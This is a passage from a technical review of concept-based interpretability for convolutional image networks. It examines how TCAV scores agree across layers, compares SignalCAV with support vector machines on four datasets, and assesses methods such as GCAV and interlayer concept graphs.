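In the paper's appendix, the last row covers scores below 0.5, but in the main text it also covers scores of exactly 0.5. The difference matters for Elements, where the researchers seem to have used four layers. With four layers, a pair scores exactly 0.5 when one layer disagrees with the other three, and the published mean is possible only if the count includes such pairs.

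### Mostly perfect agreement, with a few bad conflicts

In both networks, most pairs agreed perfectly and a minority disagreed badly. The ImageNet totals imply that at least 70 of the 96 pairs scored exactly 1. A score of 1 means that every layer with a significant result was on the same side of its null score. The 13 lowest-scoring pairs averaged below 0.3. On Elements, scores between 0.5 and 1 are impossible with four layers, so the other 532 pairs must all have scored 1.

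An analyst could therefore have reported either perfect consistency, by testing only the 70 best ImageNet pairs, or constant conflict, by testing only the 13 worst.

Nobody would pick a library that lopsided by accident, but chance also affects the measured agreement. Based on the published counts, the mean of ten randomly drawn pairs would typically differ from 0.868 by about 0.08, and the mean of four pairs by about 0.14. Real libraries probably vary more, because analysts add whole concepts rather than single pairs. The same "striped" vectors are used for all six classes, so if they point in the wrong direction, they can distort six results.

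The two means are close, but the ImageNet result is further above chance. If layers fell on either side at random, the expected score would be 0.38 with four layers and 0.27 with eight. The close means are therefore not evidence that photographs and drawn shapes behave alike.

### Which concepts conflict

In the conflict on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive effect on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative effect at the next. A cross is not a square, so the concept should have a negative effect or none, and only the later layer's result fits. This conflict is not one of the 158, because it comes from the full version of Elements. The 690 pairs came from the simple version, which has no crosses.

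For ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues show conflicting scores for car wheels, docks, sidewalks and lionfish, as well as the change in "striped" for tigers and leopards. They chose these cases as illustrations, and docks, sidewalks and lionfish are not among the six classes used to compute the mean. They give the distribution of consistency scores but do not break it down by concept, so we can't tell whether textures conflict more often than objects, or whether most conflicts involve far-fetched pairs such as "waterfall" and "academic gown".

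Elements could answer a question of this kind, because the definition of each class shows which concepts ought to matter. The 690 pairs fall into three groups:

| Relation of the concept to the class | Example for "striped triangles" | Pairs | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the definition | stripes, triangle | 174 | Positive |
| Ruled out by the definition | spots, square | 408 | Negative or none |
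| Left open by the definition | red, green, blue | 108 | None |

Conflicts would be least worrying in the last group because, as Schnoor and colleagues point out for reruns, the score of a nearly neutral concept can easily change sign. If "red" has almost no effect on "striped triangles", a slight tilt of its vector towards "triangle" at one layer and away from it at another could give the two layers scores of opposite sign. A significance test wouldn't necessarily filter out these scores, because the tilt at each layer could be the same in all 30 fits.

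Conflicts among the 174 defining pairs would be much more serious, since the network has to use those concepts. The overall rate of 23% covers all three groups, so the rate for the defining pairs could be higher or lower. Averaging each group separately would show the effect of concept choice with the network, images and fitting method held fixed.

### Agreement with the penultimate layer on four datasets

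Aslam and colleagues compared layers in three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121), using faces from CelebA, skin lesions from ISIC 2019, drawn shapes from SCDB and photographs from ImageNet. They fitted 30 vectors for each concept and layer, and calculated the agreement score between the average-pooling layer and five earlier layers.

These results are for ResNet-50 with difference-of-means vectors, which the paper calls SignalCAV. The layers run from the last convolutional block back towards the input.

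| Layer | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| layer4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| layer4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| layer3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| layer3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

At layer3.4, agreement ranges from perfect on CelebA to 0.244 on ImageNet, well below the 0.5 expected from unrelated scores of 0 and 1. The ImageNet test covers only "stripes", apparently on four classes (zebra, lion, leopard and tiger). With four classes, an average gap of 0.756 requires at least three to have scores on opposite sides of 0.5 at the two layers.

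The two measures respond differently to a change near the output, so this result is not necessarily worse than the ImageNet mean of 0.868. Suppose a concept scores 0 at the first seven of eight layers and 1 at the eighth and at the average-pooling layer. Its layer consistency score over the eight layers is 0.75, because only one layer differs from the rest, but its agreement with the average-pooling layer is 0 at seven of the eight.

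The tasks differ in more than their concepts. Each has its own network weights, and ImageNet has a thousand classes where the other tasks have two. The number of concept images and the kind of negative image also differ. Any of these could produce the differences in the table, so the table is not enough to conclude that facial attributes give consistent scores and stripes do not.

The results for the other two networks make concepts an even less convincing explanation. The table below shows SignalCAV agreement averaged over each network's five layers.

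| Network | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Every row uses the same concepts, but the ranking of the datasets by agreement changes. CelebA has the highest agreement in two networks and the lowest in the third. If the concepts alone determined agreement, the ranking should be roughly the same in all three networks, so any effect the concepts have must depend on the network and on which of its layers the analyst tests.

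### Concepts that nearly define the class

The perfect agreement on CelebA may result mostly from choosing concepts that are too easy. One of the two CelebA tasks is to tell men from women, and the concepts are "bald", "mustache", "lipstick" and "necktie". Almost everyone in CelebA with the "lipstick" label is a woman, and almost everyone with any of the other three is a man.

A difference-of-means vector for "lipstick" therefore contains most of the difference between an average woman and an average man. Any layer that separates the two classes will probably have a positive sensitivity to that vector for the class "woman", so the layers could agree perfectly even if they represented lipstick itself quite differently or not at all.

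The published figures confirm that the scores were saturated. In ResNet-50, the CelebA scores had an average standard deviation of 0.000 between fits. A single vector at the average-pooling layer can score only 0 or 1, so all 30 vectors for a concept must have scored the same. Since the earlier layers agreed to three decimal places, their scores must also have been practically 0 or 1.

Agreement between saturated scores is still informative, because the layers could have saturated at opposite extremes. But it shows only that the layers agree on the direction of very strong effects. A concept that helps with some faces and not others, such as "eyeglasses", would be a harder test of agreement.

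Testing each concept against both classes adds little, because the final layer's weights for the two classes usually end up nearly opposite. During training, each update usually changes them by equal and opposite amounts.

### A reversal that may count eight times

In DenseNet-121, a single reversal can pull the average down sharply. "Necktie" has a SignalCAV score of 1.000 for the non-blond class at both denselayer16, the last convolutional layer before average pooling, and the average-pooling layer, so the two layers agree completely on this concept. Yet the agreement score for the whole CelebA library at denselayer16 is only 0.200.

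Aslam and colleagues do not explain this figure in the paper. One possibility follows from the likely make-up of the library, which has two pairs from the hair-colour task ("necktie" with each class) and eight from the task of telling men from women (four concepts with each of two classes). If the two hair-colour pairs agree fully and the other eight disagree fully, the average is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 8 \times 0}{10} = 0.2$$

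This is an inference, and other combinations of scores could give the same average. But the CelebA scores in this network barely vary between fits, which suggests that most are close to 0 or 1. The gaps would then also be close to 0 or 1, as the explanation requires.

If it is correct, the eight disagreements probably have one cause. All four concepts are strongly associated with gender, so their vectors at denselayer16 may share a direction that slightly lowers the correct logit. The agreement is 0.999 one layer earlier, at denselayer15.

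DenseNet's design makes such a reversal plausible. In its standard form, each of these layers adds 32 channels to a growing stack, and average pooling receives all 1,024. If the researchers recorded only what denselayer16 itself outputs, they measured each concept in about 3% of the channels the classifier uses. Those 32 channels could work weakly against the class while the other 992 outweigh them. TCAV counts only the sign of a sensitivity, so this weak effect would appear as complete disagreement.

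A low agreement score for a whole library therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most of its concepts are unstable. Here, the low score may come from one direction at one layer, which was measured with four overlapping concepts and counted once for each class.

### SignalCAV and support vector machines

Aslam and colleagues instead attribute much of the disagreement between layers to the linear classifier that produces the concept vector. They recommend SignalCAV over a support vector machine. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine by default.

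A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the positive and negative images. The images closest to the boundary determine its position, so replacing a few negative images can change the vector's direction. SignalCAV uses the average of all the images, so a few unusual ones matter less.

Pahde and colleagues, who introduced SignalCAV and now call it the pattern-based CAV, derive it by reversing the usual prediction. A classifier predicts from the activations whether an image shows the concept. SignalCAV predicts each activation from the label $t$, which is 1 for a positive image and 0 for a negative one. The slope of this regression is the covariance of the activation and the label divided by the variance of the label. If a share $p$ of the images are positive, the slopes form the vector

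$$v = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, t)}{\text{Var}(t)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-})}{p(1-p)} = \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}$$

where $\bar{a}^{+}$ and $\bar{a}^{-}$ are the mean activations of the positive and negative images.

The two methods respond in opposite ways to the scale of the activations, which matters because scales differ between layers. Suppose a network multiplies one activation by 1,000 and the next layer divides it by 1,000, so the output stays the same. The gradient for that activation becomes 1,000 times smaller and its SignalCAV entry becomes 1,000 times larger, so their product, the activation's contribution to the sensitivity, doesn't change. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller instead, so the contribution becomes a million times smaller. With logistic regression, rescaling can therefore change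 the sign of the total sensitivity even though it doesn't change the network's output.

To test the effect on TCAV, they generated pictures of birds in ten classes. A single part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5, and the largest possible distance was also 0.5. SignalCAV reached this maximum in all three networks, but support vector machines and three other kinds of linear classifier reached it only in ResNet-18.

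The ResNet-18 result may be uninformative. If the activations came from the end of its last convolutional block, only linear operations followed, so any single vector, even a random one, would have scored 0 or 1 and been at the maximum distance. The measure also treats a score of 0 the same as a score of 1. The VGG16 result is better evidence because non-linear layers follow its last convolutional layer.

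### How much the fitting method explains

The next table averages the agreement that Aslam and colleagues report over 15 layers for each dataset, five in each of the three networks.

| Dataset | SignalCAV | Support vector machine | Layers where SignalCAV agrees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.84 | 11 (2 ties) |
| ISIC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 12 |
| SCDB | 0.79 | 0.63 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.80 | 6 |

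SignalCAV increases average agreement by 0.07 to 0.16 on three datasets and reduces it by 0.06 on ImageNet. The fitting method clearly affects agreement, but it can't account for all the differences between datasets. At layer3.4 of ResNet-50, switching methods changes agreement by at most 0.20 on any dataset, while SignalCAV's agreement differs by 0.76 between CelebA and ImageNet.

The fitting method also changes which dataset looks most consistent. With SignalCAV, ImageNet has the lowest average agreement of the four datasets, but with support vector machines it has the second highest.

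### The agreement that average pooling guarantees

Part of SignalCAV's advantage comes from layers where its agreement is mathematically guaranteed. Difference-of-means vectors from the same images must give the same TCAV scores at ResNet-50's layer4.2 and at the average-pooling layer, because pooling is the only operation between them. The same applies to Mixed_7c, the last convolutional block of Inception-v3.

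The measurements are close to this prediction. SignalCAV has an agreement of 1.000 at both blocks on CelebA, ISIC and ImageNet. On SCDB, its agreement is 0.955 in ResNet-50 and 0.963 in Inception-v3. The researchers probably drew different SCDB images for different layers, since identical images would have given exactly 1, apart from rounding. The shortfall of about 0.04 would then be sampling noise, not a difference between the layers.

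Without these two blocks, SignalCAV's average advantage falls from 0.07 to 0.03 on CelebA and from 0.13 to 0.11 on ISIC, and stays at 0.16 on SCDB. Most of the gain on ISIC and SCDB therefore comes from layers where agreement was not certain in advance.

Support vector machines have no such guarantee, because they can use differences between positions that pooling removes. For example, suppose a channel has two positions. The concept raises the activation at the first position by 1, while changes in lighting raise the first activation by some amount and the second by half as much. If the lighting varies a lot, the classifier has to cancel its effect by subtracting twice the second activation from the first, so its vector points along (1, −2).

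Suppose the class has a positive weight for the pooled channel. The gradient is then positive and equal at both positions, so the sensitivity along (1, −2) is negative and the score is 0. Pooling leaves a single number, which is higher on average when the concept is present, so a vector fitted there is positive and scores 1. The two layers disagree completely, although the only operation between them is an average.

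The real data contain a case almost as extreme. For "necktie" and the non-blond class in Inception-v3, support vector machines give a mean score of 0.533 at Mixed_7c, with a standard deviation of 0.507. These values would result if 16 of 30 vectors scored 1 and 14 scored 0. At the average-pooling layer, all 30 score 1. For the whole CelebA library, the agreement between these two layers is only 0.420.

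The last convolutional block is therefore a useful control. Any disagreement there must come from the images or the fitting, so its size indicates how much of the disagreement at earlier layers might also come from them. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with support vector machines.

| Layer | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 (only pooling in between) | 0.913 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.950 |
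| layer3.4 | 1.000 | 0.708 | 0.595 | 0.443 |

On ISIC, agreement is 0.762 at layer4.2 and only slightly lower at layer3.4, so the disagreement about skin signs could be almost entirely a fitting problem. SignalCAV's much higher agreement of 0.885 at layer3.4 is consistent with this. On ImageNet, agreement drops from 0.950 at layer4.2 to 0.443 at layer3.4, so most of the disagreement about stripes arises further back in the network. Fitting errors may differ in size between layers, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

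### The reversal on ImageNet

Random variation between fits can't easily explain why SignalCAV does worse on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, its scores for "stripes" have an average standard deviation of only 0.047 between fits, compared with 0.134 for support vector machines. The SignalCAV scores still differ more between layers, so a score that hardly changes when an analyst redraws the negatives can depend heavily on the layer.

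Aslam and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is a more complex problem with more complicated decision boundaries, and that a difference of means may give a worse vector there. They do not test this, and results from a single ImageNet concept are not enough to confirm or rule it out.

The probe images are another possible explanation. The paper takes its stripe pictures from Broden and does not describe the negatives. If the negatives were ordinary photographs, the two sets would differ in much more than stripes, since many texture pictures are close-ups that fill the frame. A difference of means includes all these differences, in proportions that can change from layer to layer, whereas a classifier can ignore some of them. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a similar problem with difference-of-means vectors on CelebA, where the vectors for correlated attributes overlapped far more than a linear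 classifier's vectors did.

An analyst could test this explanation by keeping the network and its thousand classes and changing only the negatives, for example to close-ups of plain surfaces. If SignalCAV's agreement then rose sharply, the probe images would be the more likely cause. If it stayed low, complexity would become a more plausible explanation.

For ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines because they give higher agreement. Choosing a method this way is reasonable if the aim is only to predict an earlier layer's score with little computation, but it is a poor way to find the more accurate vector, since two layers can share the same error. It also makes agreement scores harder to compare, because an analyst who picks the method with the higher agreement for each dataset will report more agreement than one who uses a single method throughout.

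## Methods that link layers instead of comparing separate scores

Researchers have tried two ways to handle disagreement between layers. Some build one representation of a concept from all the layers, so that the scores match. Others accept that layers represent different things, and trace how the concepts at one layer contribute to those at a later one.

### One code for every layer

He et al. build a single representation, the Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV), from ordinary concept vectors fitted at each layer. These vectors differ in dimension, so they first train an autoencoder for each layer. Its encoder turns a concept vector into a code of fixed length (4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet), and its decoder is trained to recover the vector's original direction from the code.

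Codes from different encoders are not yet comparable, because nothing makes the tenth number mean the same at two layers. He and colleagues therefore align the codes by contrastive learning. They train a small network to bring together codes for the same concept from different layers, and to push them away from the codes of meaningless vectors fitted to random photographs. For a code $z$, a matching code $z_p$ from another layer and random codes $z_n$, the network minimises

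$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z,\,z_p)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,\,z_p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s(z,\,z_n)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest random codes count. The loss is low when the matching code is much closer than the random ones. It has no term that separates "striped" from "dotted", since all the negatives are random. A further term, with three times the weight, keeps each code close to what it was before alignment, which should help to keep different concepts apart.

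In the fusion stage, an attention module weighs the codes from all the layers against each other and averages the results into one code for the concept. Each layer's decoder then turns this shared code into a vector for that layer, and the researchers compute TCAV scores from these vectors as usual.

The fusion module learns by minimising both the variance of the TCAV scores between layers and how far each decoded vector has turned from the vector for that layer alone. He and colleagues give the variance three times as much weight.

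### Results for nine textures

The table shows the standard deviation of the scores between layers, with ordinary TCAV before the arrow and GCAV after it.

| Class and concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web: cobwebbed | 0.140 → 0.109 | 0.127 → 0.083 | 0.169 → 0.091 |
| Spider web: porous | 0.123 → 0.037 | 0.098 → 0.030 | 0.059 → 0.032 |
| Spider web: blotchy | 0.210 → 0.057 | 0.107 → 0.026 | 0.133 → 0.043 |
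| Zebra: dotted | 0.218 → 0.019 | 0.063 → 0.046 | 0.130 → 0.021 |
| Zebra: striped | 0.185 → 0.042 | 0.073 → 0.050 | 0.145 → 0.017 |
| Zebra: zigzagged | 0.232 → 0.027 | 0.051 → 0.049 | 0.095 → 0.031 |
| Honeycomb: honeycombed | 0.132 → 0.100 | 0.135 → 0.046 | 0.106 → 0.018 |
| Honeycomb: stratified | 0.164 → 0.059 | 0.103 → 0.042 | 0.066 → 0.017 |
| Honeycomb: paisley | 0.106 → 0.029 | 0.104 → 0.037 | 0.072 → 0.035 |
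| Average | 0.168 → 0.053 | 0.096 → 0.045 | 0.108 → 0.034 |

With ordinary TCAV, the spread depends on the network as much as on the concept. The three zebra textures are among the four most variable concepts in GoogLeNet but are the three least variable in ResNet50V2. A concept that gives steady scores in one network may therefore not give steady scores in another. The choice of layers may explain part of this difference, because the researchers tested all nine main blocks of GoogLeNet but only the last two stages of ResNet50V2.

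GCAV reduces the spread in all 27 cases, but by very different amounts. In GoogLeNet, the spread falls by 91% for "dotted" but only 22% for "cobwebbed". One possible reason is that many zebra images are borderline for "dotted", so a slight turn of the vector changes the score. "Cobwebbed" strongly affects the spider web class, and changing its scores might take a larger turn, which the training penalises.

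Three extra tests with objects also gave mixed results. The standard deviation fell from 0.175 to 0.056 for "human" in the groom class, from 0.176 to 0.098 for "car" in the cab class, and from 0.132 to 0.102 for "bird" in the robin class.

### Agreement produced by training

Because the training penalises variance between layers, low variance mainly shows that the training worked and is not independent evidence that the layers share a concept. Suppose "car" scores 0.2 at an early layer, where its vector represents box-like shapes, and 0.9 at a late layer, where it represents cars. Both scores may be right. Training could turn the vectors until both layers score about 0.55, hiding this difference from the analyst.

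Experiments by He and colleagues show how much the agreement depends on the training settings. For "striped" in GoogLeNet, ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 0.185. This fell to 0.042 when variance had three times the weight of the other term, but only to 0.172 when the weights were equal, and it rose to 0.192 when the ratio was reversed. Without the terms that preserve the original vectors, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly but the scores carried no information about the concept.

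The researchers also left out whole stages. Without fusion, the spread for all three zebra textures was larger than with ordinary TCAV. So alignment alone did not make the layers agree, and the reduction in spread depended on the fusion stage, which includes the variance penalty.

The penalty also weakens the separation between finding a concept and testing it. GCAV needs the gradients of the zebra logit to calculate the variance of TCAV scores during training, so the zebra class influences the "striped" vector, unlike in ordinary TCAV.

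He and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that the mean scores stay largely the same and that the concepts keep their relative importance. Their table mostly supports this. The order of the three concepts is unchanged for eight of the nine combinations of class and network. In the ninth, zebras in ResNet50V2, "striped" and "zigzagged" tie. The means change by 0.05 on average.

Some of the changes matter, though. In GoogLeNet, the mean for "zigzagged" and zebras falls from 0.647 to 0.503, so an apparent positive effect disappears. That may be a correction, since zebras are not zigzagged, but in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" still scores higher than "striped" after training. For honeycombs in MobileNetV2, "honeycombed" still scores higher than "stratified", but its lead shrinks from 0.098 to 0.003.

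The objection would stand even if the means were perfectly preserved. An analyst could replace each layer's score for a concept with that concept's average over all layers. This would reduce the spread to zero and leave the means and their order unchanged, but it would reveal nothing new about the network.

A test with manipulated images is more informative, because GCAV is not directly trained to pass it. He et al. altered the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of striped pictures. At that layer, the ordinary score for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose by 0.29 and the GCAV score by 0.16. GCAV was therefore more resistant to the attack, at least for this concept, but a vector that responds less to its own concept images would also be more resistant.

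SignalCAV makes a useful comparison, because Aslam and colleagues found that it often raises agreement without any training on the scores.

### Tracing how concepts combine

Some researchers don't require a concept to have the same effect at every layer. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) find concepts separately at each layer and then measure the links between concepts in different layers. They divide each of 50 images of a class into regions with similar activations, starting at the last layer and splitting the regions further at each earlier one. At each layer, they group similar regions from all the images and treat each group as a concept. ACE, by contrast, uses the same image segments for every layer.

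To link two concepts, they adapt TCAV by replacing the class logit with closeness to the later concept. Let $a$ be the early activations, $T$ the part of the network between the two layers, $v$ the early concept's vector and $q$ the centre of the later concept's group. The sensitivity is

$$S = -\nabla_a \lVert T(a) - q \rVert \cdot v$$

A positive value means that a small step along $v$ brings the later activations closer to $q$. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the description of the method requires it. The strength of the link is the fraction of the later concept's image regions that have a positive sensitivity.

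For tow trucks in VGG16, this links "wheels" and "asphalt" at one layer to "wheel on the road" at the next. Across three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background. These counts depend partly on the rule for discarding small groups, but they suggest that many early concepts have no counterpart at late layers.

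Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing one at each of four layers, which reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. They also found that concepts with stronger average paths to the class tended to come from image regions that gave the class a higher logit. This supports the links as a group but doesn't test whether any single link is right. A graph of four layers took 15 minutes on average, and one of all layers took 36 hours, so analysts will usually still have to choose layers, and the method offers no rule for choosing them.

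### The Interlayer Concept Graph

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, introduce a graph that can explain a single image. At each layer, they collect one activation vector from each of 50,000 images. Each vector contains the values of all channels at one position, and they favour positions that contribute most to the output. A clustering algorithm then divides the vectors into eight times as many groups as the layer has channels, and the centre of each group becomes a concept.

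For the last stage of a ResNet-50, this rule gives 16,384 concepts, so each group contains about three vectors on average. Some concepts may therefore describe a few similar image patches rather than a feature that recurs across many images.

To analyse an image, Kim, Han and Kwak approximate its activations at each position as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. They then run the approximated activations through the network to a later layer and measure how closely the result aligns with a concept there. Finally, they use integrated gradients, an existing attribution method, to divide this alignment score among the early concepts:

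$$\text{link} = \sum_p u_p \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\alpha \hat{a})}{\partial u_p}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\hat{a}$ denotes the approximated activations, $u_p$ is the amount of the early concept at position $p$, and $S$ is the alignment score. The factor $\alpha$ raises the activations gradually from zero to full strength.

This can reveal an influence that TCAV's tiny steps would miss. Suppose, for example, that the alignment equals the amount of an early concept up to 1, and stays at 1 for larger amounts. If the image contains an amount of 2, a small step changes nothing, so the sensitivity is zero. Integrated gradients also counts the rise between 0 and 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the link is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole effect of the concept.

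To choose an attribution method, Kim, Han and Kwak tested several on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. They deleted early concepts in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the alignment with the later concept fell. They also started with no concepts and added them in the same order. The alignment fell and rose fastest with integrated gradients, so this method was best at finding the concepts the alignment depends on.

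However, the test covers only the approximated activations. At the ResNet-50 layers for which Kim, Han and Kwak report errors, the approximation misses 37% to 69% of the activations, measured by length. The missing part may contain information that the network uses but the graph leaves out.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this gap by building the concepts into the network. The network computes its output from the concepts alone, and their contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, an early concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for a school bus. However, the method requires training a special network, so it can't explain an existing one.

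Kim, Han and Kwak illustrate their graph with individual images. For an image of a house finch, "red" at an early layer feeds into "bird chest" at a later one. Two separate TCAV tests might score "red" high at the early layer and low at the later one, which would look like disagreement. Based on the graph, the low score could instead mean that red has become part of a different concept. For a photograph of a tiger cat that the network classified as a boxer dog, the graph shows one route from the lower half of the picture to "tiger cat" and a competing route from the upper half to "boxer". These examples are plausible, but Kim, Han and Kwak do not claim that the links formally identify causes.

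Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, intervene on the network more directly by setting one channel to zero and measuring how much the activations of channels in the next layer fall. They keep a link only if the two channels also share enough of the images that activate them most. This removes links between unrelated features, but it can also remove links where the content really changes, such as when box-like shapes become part of a car. Like GCAV, the method therefore has some agreement between layers built in.

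### Following a fixed list of concepts

Methods can trace links between concepts that people listed and labelled in advance, as well as between discovered ones. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 such concepts for handwritten digits, at three levels, from strokes through local shapes to the digits themselves. For animals it uses 49 at four levels, from colours and textures to species.

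The networks are small, with three and five convolutional layers, and include an attention module that rates how relevant each concept is to an image. To find out what a filter represents, the researchers generate a picture of the pattern it has learned, overlay this on an input image, and run the result through the network. The module then gives the filter a rating for every concept, and the researchers repeat the process for many images.

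Mu and colleagues link a concept at one filter to a concept at a filter in the next layer if their ratings correlate across images. The strength of each link is the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation, rescaled so that the links from each concept add up to 1. For the digit 7, they find a path from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and then to "digit 7".

Two concepts can be correlated without one helping to produce the other. All the ratings come from the end of the network, so two filters' ratings may be correlated only because pictures of a 7 contain both a corner and a 7. With absolute values, a link can also mean that one concept rises when the other falls.

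Mu and colleagues tested whether the links matter by removing the connections between linked filters. After losing around 30% of its connections this way, the digit network, which separates even from odd numbers, fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. When they instead removed nearly 95% of the connections between unlinked filters, accuracy was still around 60%. The correlations therefore seem to pick out connections that the digit network needs.

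The results for animals are less clear. The network separates carnivores from herbivores, and one group makes up about 60% of the images. Removing linked connections did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, but accuracy eventually reached 40%, compared with about 60% for the other ways of removing connections. Mu and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of greater damage. But a network that assigned every image to the same group would score about 60% or 40%, depending on the group, so both figures could come from networks that no longer distinguish carnivores from herbivores.

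### What an analyst loses without a library

Discovery can find concepts that nobody has labeled. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found concepts for a ship's mast, which was missing from the existing annotations, and for the blaze on a dog's face, a finer detail than the annotations recorded.

As with ACE, the discovered concepts still need names. Kwon and colleagues wrote descriptions by hand, including "flags" and "clock", for circuits from a photograph of a scoreboard. Kim, Han and Kwak show the ten closest examples for each concept, and their graphs have labels such as "striped feline face". If an analyst labels one group at an early layer and another at a late layer "striped", readers may assume that the groups represent the same thing. They may also miss a real link between groups that have different labels. It is therefore best to treat the names as guesses and test them on new images.

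Discovery is also less suited to checking a particular suspicion. An analyst who wants to know whether a melanoma network uses rulers can add "ruler" to a concept library and test it at every layer. A discovery method may merge rulers with skin markings or find no ruler group, and neither result would show that rulers are irrelevant. The analyst also can't calculate an agreement score, because there is no common list of concepts to average over.

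It is possible to link layers and keep the library. Suppose an analyst has fitted "striped" vectors $u$ at an early layer and $v$ at a later one, both with linear classifiers. For each image, they can calculate

$$v \cdot J(a)\,u$$

where $J(a)$ is, as before, the matrix of slopes of the network between the two layers. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" at the early layer also raises the later classifier's output for "striped". If the values are no higher than for random early vectors, the two "striped" vectors probably represent different things. The same calculation would give an independent check of GCAV, because its training does not reward a high value.
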